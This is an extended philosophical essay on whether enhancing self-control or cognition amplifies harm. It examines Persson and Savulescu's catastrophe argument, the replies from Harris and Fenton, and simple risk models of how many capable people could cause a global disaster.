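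If they are correct, self-control could have stopped Huck from acting on the best part of his character. Rudy-Hiller, in *Inverse enkrasia and the real self*, imagines a Huck who overcomes his deep resistance and turns Jim in. Another of his examples is a habitually generous admirer of Ayn Rand, the novelist who praised selfishness. One day the admirer notices that she isn't living up to her philosophy, musters her willpower and scornfully refuses to volunteer for a local charity.

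One could object that these people must care somewhat about property or selfishness, or they wouldn't be moved to act. Rudy-Hiller replies that a norm can move people who don't care about it. For example, someone may keep a kosher diet from childhood and realise one day that the rules mean nothing to her. He concludes that his Huck and his Rand admirer are to blame for what they do, even though it doesn't express what they care about most deeply.

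Holton doubts that Huck had made up his mind. When Twain read the episode aloud on tour in the 1890s, he added a line in which Huck says "I couldn't seem to tell whether I was doing right or doing wrong". On this reading, Huck isn't akratic when he lies to the slave hunters, because he has no settled judgment to act against. He is probably weak-willed, though, because he breaks two resolutions. When he first met Jim on the run, he promised not to tell anyone. He broke that resolution when he decided to turn Jim in, and then failed to keep his resolution to turn him in.

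On Holton's reading, the effect of enhancement depends on timing. Strengthening Huck's resolve on the day of the promise might have kept him from ever getting into the canoe, whereas strengthening it when he was halfway to the shore would have sent Jim back to slavery. Huck's feelings and principles would have been much the same on both occasions, and the only relevant difference would have been which plan he was committed to.

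### What self-control does to the losing motive

The amplification claim therefore needs to be amended, because people hold values that conflict, and more self-control doesn't strengthen all of them equally. It makes a person better at pursuing the aim she endorses or has decided on, and less likely to act on motives that compete with it. The dieter's competing motive is a desire for cake, and Bruce's is fear, backed up by his belief that burglary is wrong. For Johnny, Huck and the torturer, it is concern for another person.

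Self-control helps a person act on her decision against her competing motives, so it is misleading to call it neutral between her values. It may be neutral between good people and bad people, since it helps both do what they have decided to do. If the swindling Marta has decided on the fraud, training will help her ignore her fondness for the old man, which might otherwise have protected him. But if she has decided to stop and still finds the money tempting, the same training will help her leave it alone.

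Whether this is good overall depends on how people's decisions compare with the motives that would otherwise override them. Bennett doesn't think sympathy should always win. A mother may have to hand her sick, screaming child to a doctor, and it might be wrong for her to give in to her feelings and hold on to him. Principles also help people behave decently when they are angry or depressed and their sympathies are weak. Such cases are presumably more common than Huck's, which supports Schaefer's view that stronger wills do good on average. But that may not be true in a society like Huck's, where respectable people had taught him that helping Jim was theft.

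Bennett thinks Huck wrongly supposed that he had to choose between his principles and his feelings, when he could have used his feelings to revise his principles. Bennett's example is the poet Wilfred Owen, who began the First World War as an enthusiastic soldier and was turned by his experiences into something close to a pacifist. For this to work, people have to feel the pity or revulsion that conflicts with their principles.

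### What would an enhancer actually enhance?

The torturer, Bruce and Johnny all control themselves by effort, in the middle of a conflict. *Trait Self-Control, Inhibition, and Executive Functions* (Haug, 2021) reviews evidence that people who score high on measures of self-control report fewer desires that conflict with their judgments, and don't seem to be especially good at resisting the ones they have. They also don't do noticeably better on laboratory tests of inhibition, such as the Stroop test, in which people have to name the colour a word is printed in when the word itself names a different colour. Saunders and colleagues combined five of their own studies and found little or no relationship between performance on such tests and self-reported self-control.

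Haug suggests that self-controlled people mostly prevent conflicts from arising. They study in the library instead of at home, look away from the chocolate, or think about a temptation in more abstract terms. A talent for switching between tasks may help them do this, but the evidence consists of two correlations of just under 0.2, one of which is with conscientiousness, a closely related trait. Haug presents the idea only as a hypothesis worth taking seriously. Much of the research also relies on people's ratings of their own self-control. Haug thinks these ratings can identify self-controlled people even if those people are mistaken about how they control themselves.

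This suggests that a drug that improves scores on inhibition tests might not make anyone what psychologists call highly self-controlled. It might still help somebody like Bruce, who is already inside the house and can no longer avoid the situation that frightens him. The studies compare people who differ in self-control, so they don't show what would happen if a particular person's power to resist increased.

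The other lesson is that training people to avoid temptation may be more effective, and this could be worse for the old man. Marta doesn't need to fight her fondness for him if she can arrange not to feel it. She could fill in the forms at the bank rather than in his kitchen, and keep his photographs out of sight when she visits. Haug discusses ordinary temptations like ice cream, so it is a guess that the same methods work against pity, but looking away is a fairly easy skill to transfer. Huck's sympathy stopped him because he heard Jim shouting after the canoe. If he had been better at avoiding inner conflict, he could have set out while Jim was asleep and never felt the sickness that made him reconsider.

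## The argument that cognitive enhancement alone makes catastrophe likelier

In 2008 Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that making people cleverer without making them morally better could endanger everyone, whereas the swindling Marta can ruin only one old man, or perhaps several. They think human moral psychology is badly suited to a world with nuclear weapons and engineered viruses because it evolved in small groups with simple tools, where people could affect only their immediate surroundings.

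Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes their own summary of the argument before attacking it. It has five steps:

1. Causing great harm is much easier than benefiting people to the same extent.
2. As science progresses, small groups and even single individuals become increasingly able to harm millions of people, for example with nuclear or biological weapons. Cognitive enhancement would speed this up.
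3. Even if only a tiny fraction of people are immoral enough to want to use such weapons, a population as large as humanity is bound to include some of them, unless it undergoes extensive moral enhancement.
4. Moral enhancement on the scale needed to prevent this is not sufficiently possible now and probably won't be soon.
5. Therefore scientific progress is in one respect for the worse, because it makes the misuse of such weapons likelier. Cognitive enhancement adds to this badness by speeding up science, until people find and apply effective means of moral enhancement.

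In this argument, unlike in Marta's story, the person with the bad aim doesn't have to be the one who is enhanced. Honest researchers with better memories and concentration might discover how to make a virus deadlier, and a stranger with a bad aim might then read their paper. An enhancer who managed to turn away every swindler would still contribute to this danger.

Persson and Savulescu replied to Harris in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011). Much of the exchange concerns the argument's first step, the harm-benefit asymmetry. Persson and Savulescu offer several arguments for it, some much better than others.

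### Why killing might be easier than saving

One argument is that people have more opportunities to kill many others than to save them. Anyone who drives through a busy town could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd. Most drivers never get the chance to save that many, because many people would have to be in danger and the driver would have to be in a position to help. The 2008 paper made a similar point with the 2007 Virginia Tech shooting, in which Seung-Hui Cho killed 32 people within a couple of minutes.

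Harris calls the claim "manifestly absurd" and gives the example of Jasper Schuringa, a Dutch film director who was on a flight to Detroit in December 2009. Schuringa saw smoke, jumped on a man who was trying to set off a bomb, and probably saved all 290 people on board, about nine times as many as Cho killed in a comparable time. Someone who notices a fire in a school and raises the alarm may save as many.

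Persson and Savulescu reply that they never denied that such rescues happen, and claimed only that the chance to perform one is rare and beyond the rescuer's control. They are right about this, since Schuringa could not have decided that morning to save the 290 people the bomber had decided to kill.

But this supports their larger argument less than it seems to. When a terrorist boards a plane with a bomb, the other passengers have a chance to save everyone on it. A man who prepares to release a virus gives the police, the laboratory's night guard and a suspicious relative a chance to save millions. Chances to rescue people are rare mainly because threats are rare, and a threat usually creates them. The attacker's real advantage is that he knows about the attack in advance and most of the possible rescuers don't.

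Charity looks like another counterexample. Persson and Savulescu accept that most people in rich countries could fairly easily save about 1,350 lives over a lifetime by donating to the most cost-effective aid agencies. They answer that this is possible only because of enormous global inequality and because other people have already built the agencies, so donors can't claim all the credit. This seems beside the point, because saving a life by filling in a form is easy whoever deserves the credit. The murderous driver also relies on other people's work, since someone else built the car.

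Their other answer is better. Pilots, doctors and chefs could kill hundreds of people, and societies use laws and security measures to stop them. For a fair comparison with charity, we should imagine those protections gone and add "harm" agencies that kill as cheaply as aid agencies save lives. Killing people would then be far easier than saving them. That is probably true of what human beings are able to do, but an estimate of the danger we actually face has to include the laws and security measures.

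### Smallpox

Harris's best counterexample is smallpox, which people have eradicated. Near the end of the eighteenth century it killed nearly 400,000 people a year in Europe, and estimates of its worldwide toll in the twentieth century run from 300 to 500 million deaths. When the World Health Organization stepped up its eradication campaign in 1967, smallpox threatened 60% of the world's population and killed one victim in four. A vaccination programme that ends a disease prevents the deaths it would have caused every year afterwards, so Harris finds it unlikely that permanent prevention saves fewer lives than the disease took before.

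He adds that vaccination can be as quick as shooting. Giving 32 queuing children polio vaccine on sugar lumps would take about as long as Cho's killings did. Vaccines took a long time to develop, but so did semi-automatic handguns, since firearms date from somewhere between ninth-century China and medieval Europe.

Persson and Savulescu respond with figures of their own. Smallpox killed 300 million people in the last century, and the eradication programme ran from 1967 to 1977, so on what they call a rough and generous estimate it took ten years to save 300 million lives. The programme also had to reach every country, including the poorest and worst governed. A concerted release in every major airport of a modified virus from Russian or American stores would kill at least as many people much sooner. Spreading the disease also takes less knowledge than preventing it. English settlers infected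 Aboriginal Australians and American Indians by handing out contaminated blankets, while protection required medical research.

The two sides are partly measuring different things. Harris is right about the size of the benefit. The estimate of 300 million is not generous, since it covers only about a century of deaths at the old rate and eradication has no end date. Persson and Savulescu are right that saving those people took far more work than infecting them would. But the airport attack they describe would not be easy. The attackers would have to get the virus out of a guarded store, modify it, and find reliable people to carry it to dozens of cities without anyone talking.

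Persson and Savulescu also reply that even if protecting people from smallpox were as easy as infecting them, a killer could use something else. They mention ebola, which they describe as lethal in 90% of cases. At the time, the US military had an ebola vaccine that worked in monkeys, but only within 30 minutes of exposure. European and American regulators approved an ebola vaccine in 2019, so defenders do sometimes catch up. But the general point still holds, because defenders have to prepare for every weapon an attacker might use, and any one that works is enough for an attack.

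Their nuclear example is weaker. They say there may be enough loose plutonium in the former Soviet Union for 20,000 atomic bombs, and that a "half-baked" terrorist with access to some of it could plant dirty bombs in twenty huge cities. A dirty bomb only scatters radioactive material, so it would kill far fewer people than an atomic bomb, which such a terrorist would have great trouble building.

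### Does a killing do more harm than a rescue does good?

Persson and Savulescu also argue that even if saving a life were as easy as taking one, the killer would do more harm than the rescuer does good. They compare a person's life to a house of cards. Countless conditions have to hold for her to stay alive, and removing any one of them is enough to kill her. A killer therefore deprives her of all the good her future would have contained, while a rescuer secures only one of the conditions she needs and so can't claim credit for all of that good.

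This conflicts with their own definition of a benefit, which says that to benefit someone is to make her better off than she would be without the action. Suppose a passer-by pulls a girl out of a river and she goes on to live seventy good years. Without him she would have had none of them, so he has benefited her by seventy good years. If he had pushed her in instead, he would have deprived her of the same seventy years. Thousands of other things have to go right for her to enjoy those years, but they also have to go right for the push to take that much from her. If an illness was going to kill her at thirty, the rescue does less good and the push does less harm, by the same amount. How to share out the credit matters for deciding whom to thank, but it doesn't change how much the rescue benefited her.

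The house of cards comparison does support the claim about ease, because an attacker can pull out whichever card is loosest, while defenders have to watch them all. But it exaggerates even this, because a fallen house of cards can't rebuild itself, whereas people recover from broken legs and pneumonia, and cities rebuild after earthquakes.

Persson and Savulescu use the term Ultimate Harm for making worthwhile life on this planet impossible forever, which they think a superpower could do with its nuclear weapons. They point out that nobody could confer an equally great benefit, because that would require ensuring that worthwhile life continues forever. This argument assumes that life is normally worth living. They accept that if life were worse than not existing, killing people would benefit them and saving them would be harmful.

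Harris replies that if a madman can destroy the world instantly with a doomsday machine, someone else can save it just as quickly by killing him first. Persson and Savulescu object that the rescuer does less good than the madman would have done harm, because another madman may try tomorrow, or an asteroid may hit. This repeats the credit argument and fails for the same reason. If an asteroid is going to end all life next year, the doomsday machine would have deprived the world of only one year.

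Harris is therefore right that preventing the end of the world is as good as ending it would be bad. But he overlooks that people guarding against Ultimate Harm have to succeed every time, because a single failure would leave nobody to learn from it. This difference matters more for risk, and it is the most convincing part of the asymmetry. It also doesn't require any theory about credit.

Harris also thinks the asymmetry relies on a moral distinction between acts and omissions, which he is sure Savulescu rejects. But Persson and Savulescu only deny that not harming someone counts as a benefit. If it did, everyone who drove past a crowd without swerving into it would have conferred an enormous benefit, and benefiting people would be very easy. One can believe that letting a man drown is as bad as drowning him and still deny that we save the life of everyone we don't push into a river.

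### Who would use the weapons?

The second step, that science lets fewer people cause more destruction, fits the history reasonably well. In the mid-twentieth century, a few states became able to destroy the world with nuclear weapons. Persson and Savulescu expect that many more people, "perhaps millions", will acquire such power in this century through biological weapons, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence or cyberterrorism. That number is a guess, and the argument fits some weapons better than others. *An Unfit Future* (Coyne, 2018) notes that the likelihood of anyone using nuclear weapons depends on the systems around them, which are mainly military. A physicist with an excellent memory still can't launch a missile alone, but a biologist might be able to do more harm without such systems.

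Science also produces defences. Harris suggests that cognitively enhanced researchers might develop a vaccine in time to stop an engineered virus, or work out how to divert an asteroid. He also doubts that wickedness is the main danger. The astronomer Martin Rees has warned that someone could cause a disaster through incompetence alone. Cognitive enhancement might make such people more competent, but moral enhancement wouldn't.

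Persson and Savulescu agree that incompetence and negligence are dangerous, but say they claimed only that moral enhancement is necessary to remove the danger, not that it is sufficient. This is fair, but the concession weakens their argument. The larger the share of the danger that comes from mistakes, the more of the danger cognitive enhancement could remove, even while it makes deliberate attacks easier.

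The third step, that some people would want to use the weapons, is hard to deny. If only one person in a hundred million wanted to, that would be eighty people in a population of eight billion. They would also need the materials and the skill, and would have to avoid getting caught.

The proportion of dangerous people may not be fixed either. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* describes ways enhancement could weaken what normally keeps people from harming others. A ruthless businessman might take something to suppress his altruism. A drug that helped soldiers forget might let them commit atrocities repeatedly without suffering post-traumatic stress. Such a drug might be good for a soldier while removing one of the few things that would have stopped him from committing another atrocity.

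Harris objects to the remedy proposed in the third step. The 2008 paper warns that "very few" vicious people are enough to put everyone at unacceptable risk, and infers that moral enhancement would have to extend to all of us. Yet it claims only that such enhancement could reduce malevolence. If a few vicious people are already too many, a worldwide programme that leaves a few hasn't solved the problem. Persson and Savulescu could rightly reply that having fewer vicious people would reduce the danger. But stronger locks on laboratories would also reduce it, without anyone having to undergo enhancement.

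*Moral bioenhancement and agential risks* argues that moral enhancement could significantly increase the threat from some kinds of malicious agents while reducing the threat from others. One person it might make more dangerous is a man who plans to poison a city's water to avenge his people. He may already have a very strong sense of justice, one of the two attitudes Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen.

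Harris agrees with Persson and Savulescu on the fourth step, that effective moral enhancement by biological means is a long way off, but disagrees with them about how much older methods such as education and law can achieve. Persson and Savulescu think that moral progress since Confucius, Buddha and Socrates has been small compared with technological progress, though they also cite a figure from Steven Pinker that points the other way. If the wars of the twentieth century had killed the same proportion of people as the wars of a typical tribal society, two billion would have died instead of 100 million. This twentyfold difference came about without biological moral enhancement, in a century of terrible new weapons. Persson and Savulescu answer that a single outbreak of violence could now wipe out all life. They have a point, since we can infer little from a falling average about the worst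 war that might still happen.

### Catastrophe without villains

The five steps are about people who want to cause harm, but Persson and Savulescu also describe how Ultimate Harm could come about when hardly anyone wants it. *Summary of Unfit for the Future* (2015), which condenses the argument of their 2012 book, names catastrophic changes to the climate or environment alongside weapons of mass destruction. It attributes the danger to the limits of ordinary moral psychology. People care most about the near future and about themselves and those close to them, and they can't respond adequately to the suffering of large groups.

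*The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* separates dangers in a similar way. People developed nuclear weapons and biological warfare in order to destroy. Climate change, antibiotic resistance and the spread of diseases from animals depend instead on widespread apathy about changing one's behaviour. Coyne observes that he rarely sees the harm his own consumption does, because the pollution happens elsewhere and the rubbish goes to a remote landfill.

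Amplification makes this worse through ordinary activities. People with more energy and better planning may earn more, travel more and buy more. Even the helpful Marta, if she drives to her neighbour's house, burns more petrol now that she actually goes every Sunday. Her aims are good and her share of the damage is tiny, but the total is large when several billion people do the same.

The harm-benefit asymmetry gives this route much less support. A single driver can kill a crowd in seconds, but heating the planet takes billions of people many decades. Both routes involve a complicated system that can fail in many ways.

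The two dangers also need different remedies. To stop terrorists from using viruses, moral enhancement has to reach the few people least likely to volunteer for it. With climate change, it would help if most people cared somewhat more about strangers and the future, even if some never changed. Harris's objection that the remedy must reach everyone is therefore much stronger against the argument about weapons. But greater intelligence could help more with climate change, since better scientists might find cheaper ways to cut emissions without anyone becoming less selfish. Coyne thinks Persson and Savulescu underestimate how complex the ecological crisis is.

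### Worse in one respect, or worse overall?

The fifth step is that scientific progress is for the worse *in one respect*. This modest conclusion follows from the second, third and fourth steps and does not depend on the first. If science makes terrible weapons easier to get, some people would use them, and nothing will soon change those people's minds, then science is for the worse in that respect, even if saving lives is as easy as taking them. Harris's argument about smallpox, even if correct, would not refute this conclusion.

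The claim that cognitive enhancement makes catastrophe likelier is modest because it is compatible with enormous benefits. Cars are bad in one respect because they kill pedestrians, but they also get people to hospital. To show that faster science is bad on balance, Persson and Savulescu would have to show that the new defences and cures don't make up for the new weapons, which does require something like the asymmetry.

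Harris calls the caveat about "one respect" disingenuous. He points out that Persson and Savulescu also say in the 2008 paper that eliminating the risk would require cognitive enhancement to come with moral enhancement for everyone, and he takes this to mean that cognitive enhancement is otherwise unacceptable. They reply that they expressly declined to settle the balance between the good and bad effects of science. They are right about the wording of their conclusion, but readers had some reason to suspect them of a stronger claim. Fenton (2010), in *The perils of failing to enhance*, quotes another passage from the same paper, in which they say it "will be bad for us" that scientific knowledge continues to grow even by traditional means.

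In a later paper they make a stronger claim, speculating that technological development became worse *all things considered* about half a century ago, when science first provided the means of causing Ultimate Harm, and that it will remain so as long as people can't handle those means responsibly. They don't say that technology has been bad since the Stone Age, and they don't recommend stopping its development.

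Fenton thinks Persson and Savulescu are pessimistic because they undervalue the benefits. Their 2008 paper compares scientific advance to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain, which it would be "almost crazy" to enter. They consider the gain small because we already live so well. Fenton replies that a great many people don't, and that scientific progress could make a large difference to those who struggle with disease, disability or crop failure. Gunson and McLachlan (2013), in *Risk, Russian-roulette and lotteries*, also find the lottery comparison unconvincing. They accuse Persson and Savulescu of confusing risk with uncertainty, because people know the odds in a lottery but not the odds that a new discovery will end the world.

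Persson and Savulescu had also written that each person's cognitive enhancement is likely to be bad for other people. Fenton responds by citing Allen Buchanan, who argues that some enhancements become more valuable to each person as more people have them. For example, a clever economist gets more done if the politicians she has to persuade are clever too. Fenton thinks that assuming individuals get the benefits of enhancement while society bears the risks biases the argument against enhancement from the start.

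Fenton also argues that forgoing enhancement could itself be fatal. If climate change threatens human survival and only enhanced scientists can find a solution in time, a society that refuses to enhance them is risking catastrophe too. She overstates this when she says that without such enhancement we will "almost certainly" not find a solution, since unenhanced scientists have solved hard problems before. But she needs to show only that holding back carries some risk of catastrophe, because then a special concern for human survival no longer automatically favours caution. Persson and Savulescu have answered that their case depends on giving extra weight to even very slight risks of catastrophe, but in Fenton's example that weight also applies to the risk of holding back.

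### Moral enhancement needs science too

Fenton's other main objection is that Persson and Savulescu's remedy depends on the scientific progress they are worried about. They want drugs or genetic changes that make people more altruistic and just, but nobody knows how to make these. They concede that finding out will take significant scientific advances, which cognitive enhancement would probably speed up. Pressing on with science helps the people who want to misuse it, but if we slow down, the remedy may never arrive. Gordon and Ragonese develop the same point from Harris's complaint that while we wait for moral enhancement, people will go on dying of diseases that enhanced researchers might have cured. They add that the wait also postpones moral enhancement itself, which leaves us with a "spinning wheel of delays".

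*The current debate* judges that Persson and Savulescu answered most of Fenton's criticisms well but never answered this one, and proposes to answer it for them by integrating cognitive and moral enhancement. But their reply to Harris contains an answer. They say it would hardly be coherent to put cognitive enhancement on hold when we might need it to develop moral enhancement in time. They ask why we can't have both, with enhanced scientists devoting some of their research to moral enhancement.

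This removes the contradiction but changes the argument's practical conclusion. The argument was first a reason to hesitate about cognitive enhancement and is now mainly a reason to fund research on moral enhancement. Someone who shares Harris's enthusiasm for cleverer scientists could accept most of that but doubt that the research will work.

A policy of pursuing both cognitive and moral enhancement could still deliver the cognitive kind first. Drugs that modestly improve attention or memory already exist, but no drug makes people reliably just. Persson and Savulescu admit that moral enhancement may take "too much time". If enhanced researchers made it cheap to engineer a deadly virus within ten years, but needed forty to produce a treatment that made people less willing to release it, the policy would have made the danger worse for thirty years. During those years people would have to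 rely on vaccines, police work and guarded laboratories, which is roughly what Harris wanted from the start.

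## When added capacity does more harm than good: a worked model

Nobody knows how many people would use enhanced abilities to do harm, or how much good everyone else would do with theirs. Simple formulas can still show how these quantities combine.

Ahlskog (2017), in *Moral Enhancement Should Target Self-Interest and Cognitive Capacity*, starts with one person who divides a limited resource, G, such as money, waking hours or mental effort, among herself, the people close to her and everyone else. Three weights, s, n and w, measure how much she cares about each. Her satisfaction from each recipient's share grows with the square root of that share, so every further unit given to the same recipient matters less to her than the one before, and she never gives everything to whoever she cares about most. She does best by dividing G in proportion to the squares of the weights.

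Suppose the weights are 6, 3 and 1 and she has ten free hours a week. The squares are 36, 9 and 1, so she spends about 7.8 hours on herself, 2.0 hours on family and friends, and thirteen minutes on everyone else. If enhancement gives her the equivalent of twenty hours, she spends 15.7 hours on herself, 3.9 hours on family and friends, and twenty-six minutes on everyone else, though she cares no more about them than before. Ahlskog compares this to a poor man who suddenly gets a high income and can give more to charity, and concludes that "nobody loses".

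Strengthening one of her attachments, by contrast, always takes time from someone else. If n rises from 3 to 4 while she still has ten hours, her family gets three hours and the strangers' share falls from thirteen minutes to eleven. This is why Ahlskog would rather weaken self-interest than strengthen empathy.

The evidence that extra capacity makes people more helpful is thin, as Ahlskog admits. Some studies find that more intelligent people are modestly more helpful, and others find no difference. Studying tired people might show what happens when G falls, but lack of sleep also dulls empathy, so it may change the weights too. Experiments in which people share out money don't test the idea, because the experimenter fixes the amount.

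Ahlskog applies the model only to people with some concern for others. He concedes in a footnote that someone who wants to hurt people would behave worse with more G. He is concerned with problems like climate change and antibiotic resistance, where many small selfish decisions add up, not with stopping lone terrorists.

Even if the model excludes people who have no concern for others, someone can still lose. The swindling Marta may be devoted to her sister and give a little to charity, so the model covers her. The hours she spends robbing the old man count as hours spent on herself. Doubling her capacity therefore helps her sister but harms the old man.

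The same difficulty affects the problems Ahlskog wants to solve. When G doubles, the person with weights 6, 3 and 1 gives strangers thirteen more minutes and herself almost eight more hours, which she might spend driving or flying. If an hour spent on herself does strangers one thirty-sixth as much harm as an hour spent on them does good, the extra capacity leaves them no better off. Any more harm than that leaves them worse off. Ahlskog does say it would be preferable to reduce self-interest first, and this calculation suggests that the order matters a great deal for climate change.

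### When some people are hostile

The next three calculations add hostile people, irreversible disasters and self-control. They are illustrations with invented numbers, not findings from the literature.

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, a fraction p are hostile. Each hostile person does k units of harm a year, and everyone else does one unit of good. The net good per person each year is (1 − p) − pk. If ten people are hostile and k is 50, the town gains 990 units and loses 500, for a net gain of 490. Doubling everyone's capacity raises that to 980. If k is 200 instead, the town has a net loss of 1,010 units a year before enhancement and 2,020 after it.

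Doubling everyone's capacity therefore doubles the total but never turns a gain into a loss. The town breaks even when p = 1/(1 + k), which is 10% if k is 9, 1% if k is 99, and one person in a million if k is 999,999.

In this model, Persson and Savulescu's claim that harming is easier than helping means that k is large. But if k were large enough to make enhancement harmful, harm would already exceed good in the town before anybody was enhanced. Schools, breakfast and a good night's sleep would also do more harm than good, because they raise everyone's capacity too. Very few people believe that. Someone who thinks ordinary life is good on balance but that enhancing everyone would be bad has to believe that harm grows faster than good as capacity rises.

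Added capacity might increase harm more than it increases good. Suppose Marta's fraud takes thirty-five Sundays and the old man will stop trusting her if she misses one. If she has a 90% chance of turning up on any given Sunday, her chance of completing the fraud is 2.5%. If training raises the 90% to 99%, that chance rises to 70%, about twenty-eight times higher. If Marta is instead visiting to help her neighbour, the same training makes much less difference, because a missed Sunday means only one fewer visit. Her expected number of visits rises from about thirty-two to about thirty-five.

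In the town with ten hostile people and a k of 50, enhancement would do net harm if doubling the hostile people's capacity quadrupled the harm they did. The others would do 1,980 units of good and the hostile people 2,000 units of harm, turning a net gain of 490 into a loss of 20. But plenty of good projects, like Marta's fraud, achieve nothing if one step fails. A vaccine that fails its last trial saves nobody, so researchers might also gain disproportionately from being slightly more reliable.

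The outcome also depends on who gets the enhancement. If only the ten hostile people took it, and the harm they did merely doubled, the town would be 10 units behind. If only the other 990 took it, the town would be 1,480 units ahead.

### When one disaster is enough

Other people's good work can make up for a burglary in the town, but not for the end of civilization. For a catastrophe like that, we need to know the chance that at least one person causes it. Suppose N people could cause it, and each has a chance q of doing so in a given year. Each person then has a chance 1 − q of refraining. If they all decide independently, the chance that everyone refrains is (1 − q)^N, so the chance that at least one person acts is 1 − (1 − q)^N.

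With q at one in a million a year, the results are as follows.

| People able to cause the catastrophe | Chance in one year | Chance in a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 10% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |

Raising people's capacities is enough to move a society down the table, even though the people in the bottom row have no worse aims than those in the top row.

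A small rise in average ability can also produce a large rise in N. Suppose ability follows a bell curve and making the weapon requires ability at least four standard deviations above the mean, which about one person in 32,000 has. If everyone's ability rises by half a standard deviation, about one person in 4,300 can make it, over seven times as many. The number of people able to design an equally difficult vaccine would rise by the same factor.

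The physician John Sotos uses the same formula in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) to estimate how long technological civilizations last. He assumes that the number of people or states able to end civilization and the yearly chance that each does so stay constant. The number of years until a civilization has a 50% chance of having ended is then about 0.7 divided by the product of these two numbers. If a million people each have a one-in-a-million chance per year, that is about eight months. If each person's chance is one in a billion, it is about 700 years.

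Sotos counts only people who could both make a weapon and deliver it. For nuclear weapons, he puts the number at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. To see how much biotechnology might raise it, he searched a database of medical research for articles on genetic techniques published between 2008 and 2015. He found over 1.5 million authors' names, about 180,000 of which appeared on five or more articles. He accepts that far fewer people were engineering organisms, but he thinks a few innovations could quickly raise the number able to end civilization to 10,000. If each had a one in ten million chance of doing so in a year, civilization would have a 1% chance of ending within about ten years.

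The author count is a real measurement, but of something rather different from the ability to end civilization. The yearly chance per person is a guess, and it affects the answer just as much. The model does show how safe each person would have to be. Sotos imagines a million hospital workers who engineer contagious viruses to treat cancer. To keep the risk below 1% over ten years, each worker's yearly chance would have to be below one in a billion, which he thinks may be impossible "given human nature".

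Faster growth in abilities shortens a civilization's survival. Sotos calculates that a median survival time of 600 years would fall to about 190 if the number of capable people grew by 1% a year.

Enhancement would also have benefits while civilization lasted. In a model with constant risk, the average time until the catastrophe is about 1/(Nq) years. If enhancement doubles the good that people do each year and also doubles N, they do twice as much good for half as long, and the expected total doesn't change. The total rises if civilization also faces dangers that don't depend on N, such as asteroids, and falls if N grows faster than the yearly benefits.

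### Bostrom's apocalyptic residual

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom asks who would want to use such a weapon. He uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves, whether from ideology, revenge, delusion or curiosity. He finds it plausible that this group includes more than one person in a million, which would be over 8,000 people in a population of eight billion. The danger comes from those in the group who also have the means to act.

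If we pick N capable people at random from a population in which one person in a million is willing, the same formula gives the chance that at least one of them is willing. But the risk builds up differently over time. In Sotos's model, each of 1,000 capable people has the same small chance of acting every year, so the risk reaches 10% over a century. If willingness is instead a lasting trait, and none of the 1,000 has it, the passing years add no risk. Even if all 1,000 were replaced every twenty-five years, the risk over the century would be only about 0.4%.

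Capable people are not a random sample of the population, though, because someone who wants to destroy the world has a reason to study virology. Sotos notes that a single such person, once qualified, reduces a civilization's survival time to zero.

Bostrom doubts that improving people's motives would help much against weapons that anyone could use. He suggests that halving the residual, the group of people willing to use such weapons, might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. We don't know whether the next terrible weapon would need one willing user or many thousands to devastate civilization, and halving the group prevents disaster only if the number needed lies between its old size and its new one.

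By the same reasoning, doubling the number of capable people would presumably raise the risk only about as much as halving the residual would lower it. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's estimate as a reason to expect little from moral enhancement should not worry much about a mild cognitive enhancement either. A change that made a hundred times as many people capable would be more worrying.

### Impulse and planning

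None of these formulas allows greater capacity to reduce the harm a person does. Self-control often does reduce it, because people do many harmful things on impulse. Let c be a person's self-control, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Let I be the harm she would do on impulse at c = 0, and P the harm she would do by planning at c = 1. If impulsive harm falls linearly to zero as c rises, and planned harm rises linearly from zero, the total is I(1 − c) + Pc. More self-control reduces this total only if I is greater than P.

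A man who gets into fights when drunk and occasionally cheats his customers might have an I of 10 and a P of 4. If his self-control rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the harm he does falls from 8.2 to 6.4. Marta, the swindler, snaps at people but does most of her damage by planning, so she might have an I of 4 and a P of 10. The same increase in self-control raises the harm she does from 5.8 to 7.6.

Suppose 95 people are like him and five are like her. Training all of them reduces total harm by 162 units, because each of the 95 does 1.8 units less and each of the five does 1.8 units more. But if each of the five could do 200 units of planned harm instead of 10, training would add 294 units of harm from them, more than the 171 units it prevented among the other 95. Self-control can therefore improve the behaviour of 95% of wrongdoers and still increase the total harm. A study of offenders could miss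 this if it counted offences without measuring the harm each one caused.

The formula leaves out kind impulses. As a torturer's self-control rises, her pity weakens along with her other impulses, and the harm it used to prevent would have to be counted against the gain in self-control.

### Which assumptions matter most

The formula for the chance of at least one disaster assumes that people act independently, which can badly overstate the risk. Suppose people consider such an attack only during a world crisis, which happens one year in ten, and that each capable person's chance of acting is then one in 100,000. Each person's average chance is still one in a million a year. But with a million capable people, an attack is almost certain in a crisis year and impossible in any other, so the chance in a year picked at random is 10%, not the 63% the formula gives. Sotos argues that allowing the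 yearly chance to vary around an average would only make survival less likely. That is true when the chance differs between people, but not when it rises for everyone at the same time.

Someone who wants to exterminate humanity may also need accomplices. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, agree that among eight billion people at least a handful almost certainly have this aim. But they argue that it would currently be much harder for one person to achieve than for a group, and that the members of a group would usually all have to share the motive. This is more likely than multiplying their individual chances would imply, because people with strange beliefs look for each other. Still, the need for accomplices makes the risk much lower than a count of disturbed individuals suggests, and Kallenborn and Ackerman think terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause human extinction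 or a global collapse in the near to medium term.

Kallenborn and Ackerman give the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult in which a group of people shared the hope of bringing about an apocalyptic war. The cult sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed thirteen people. Kallenborn and Ackerman observe that the ambitions of such groups have far exceeded their abilities. This suggests that the groups' lack of ability has been protecting us, and that enhancement could weaken that protection.

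The calculations also hold defences fixed. If defenders stopped 99% of attempts, the yearly risk from a million capable people would fall from 63% to 1%. To keep the risk constant, defenders have to stop half of the attempts that would otherwise get through when the number of capable people doubles, and 99.9% when it rises a thousandfold.

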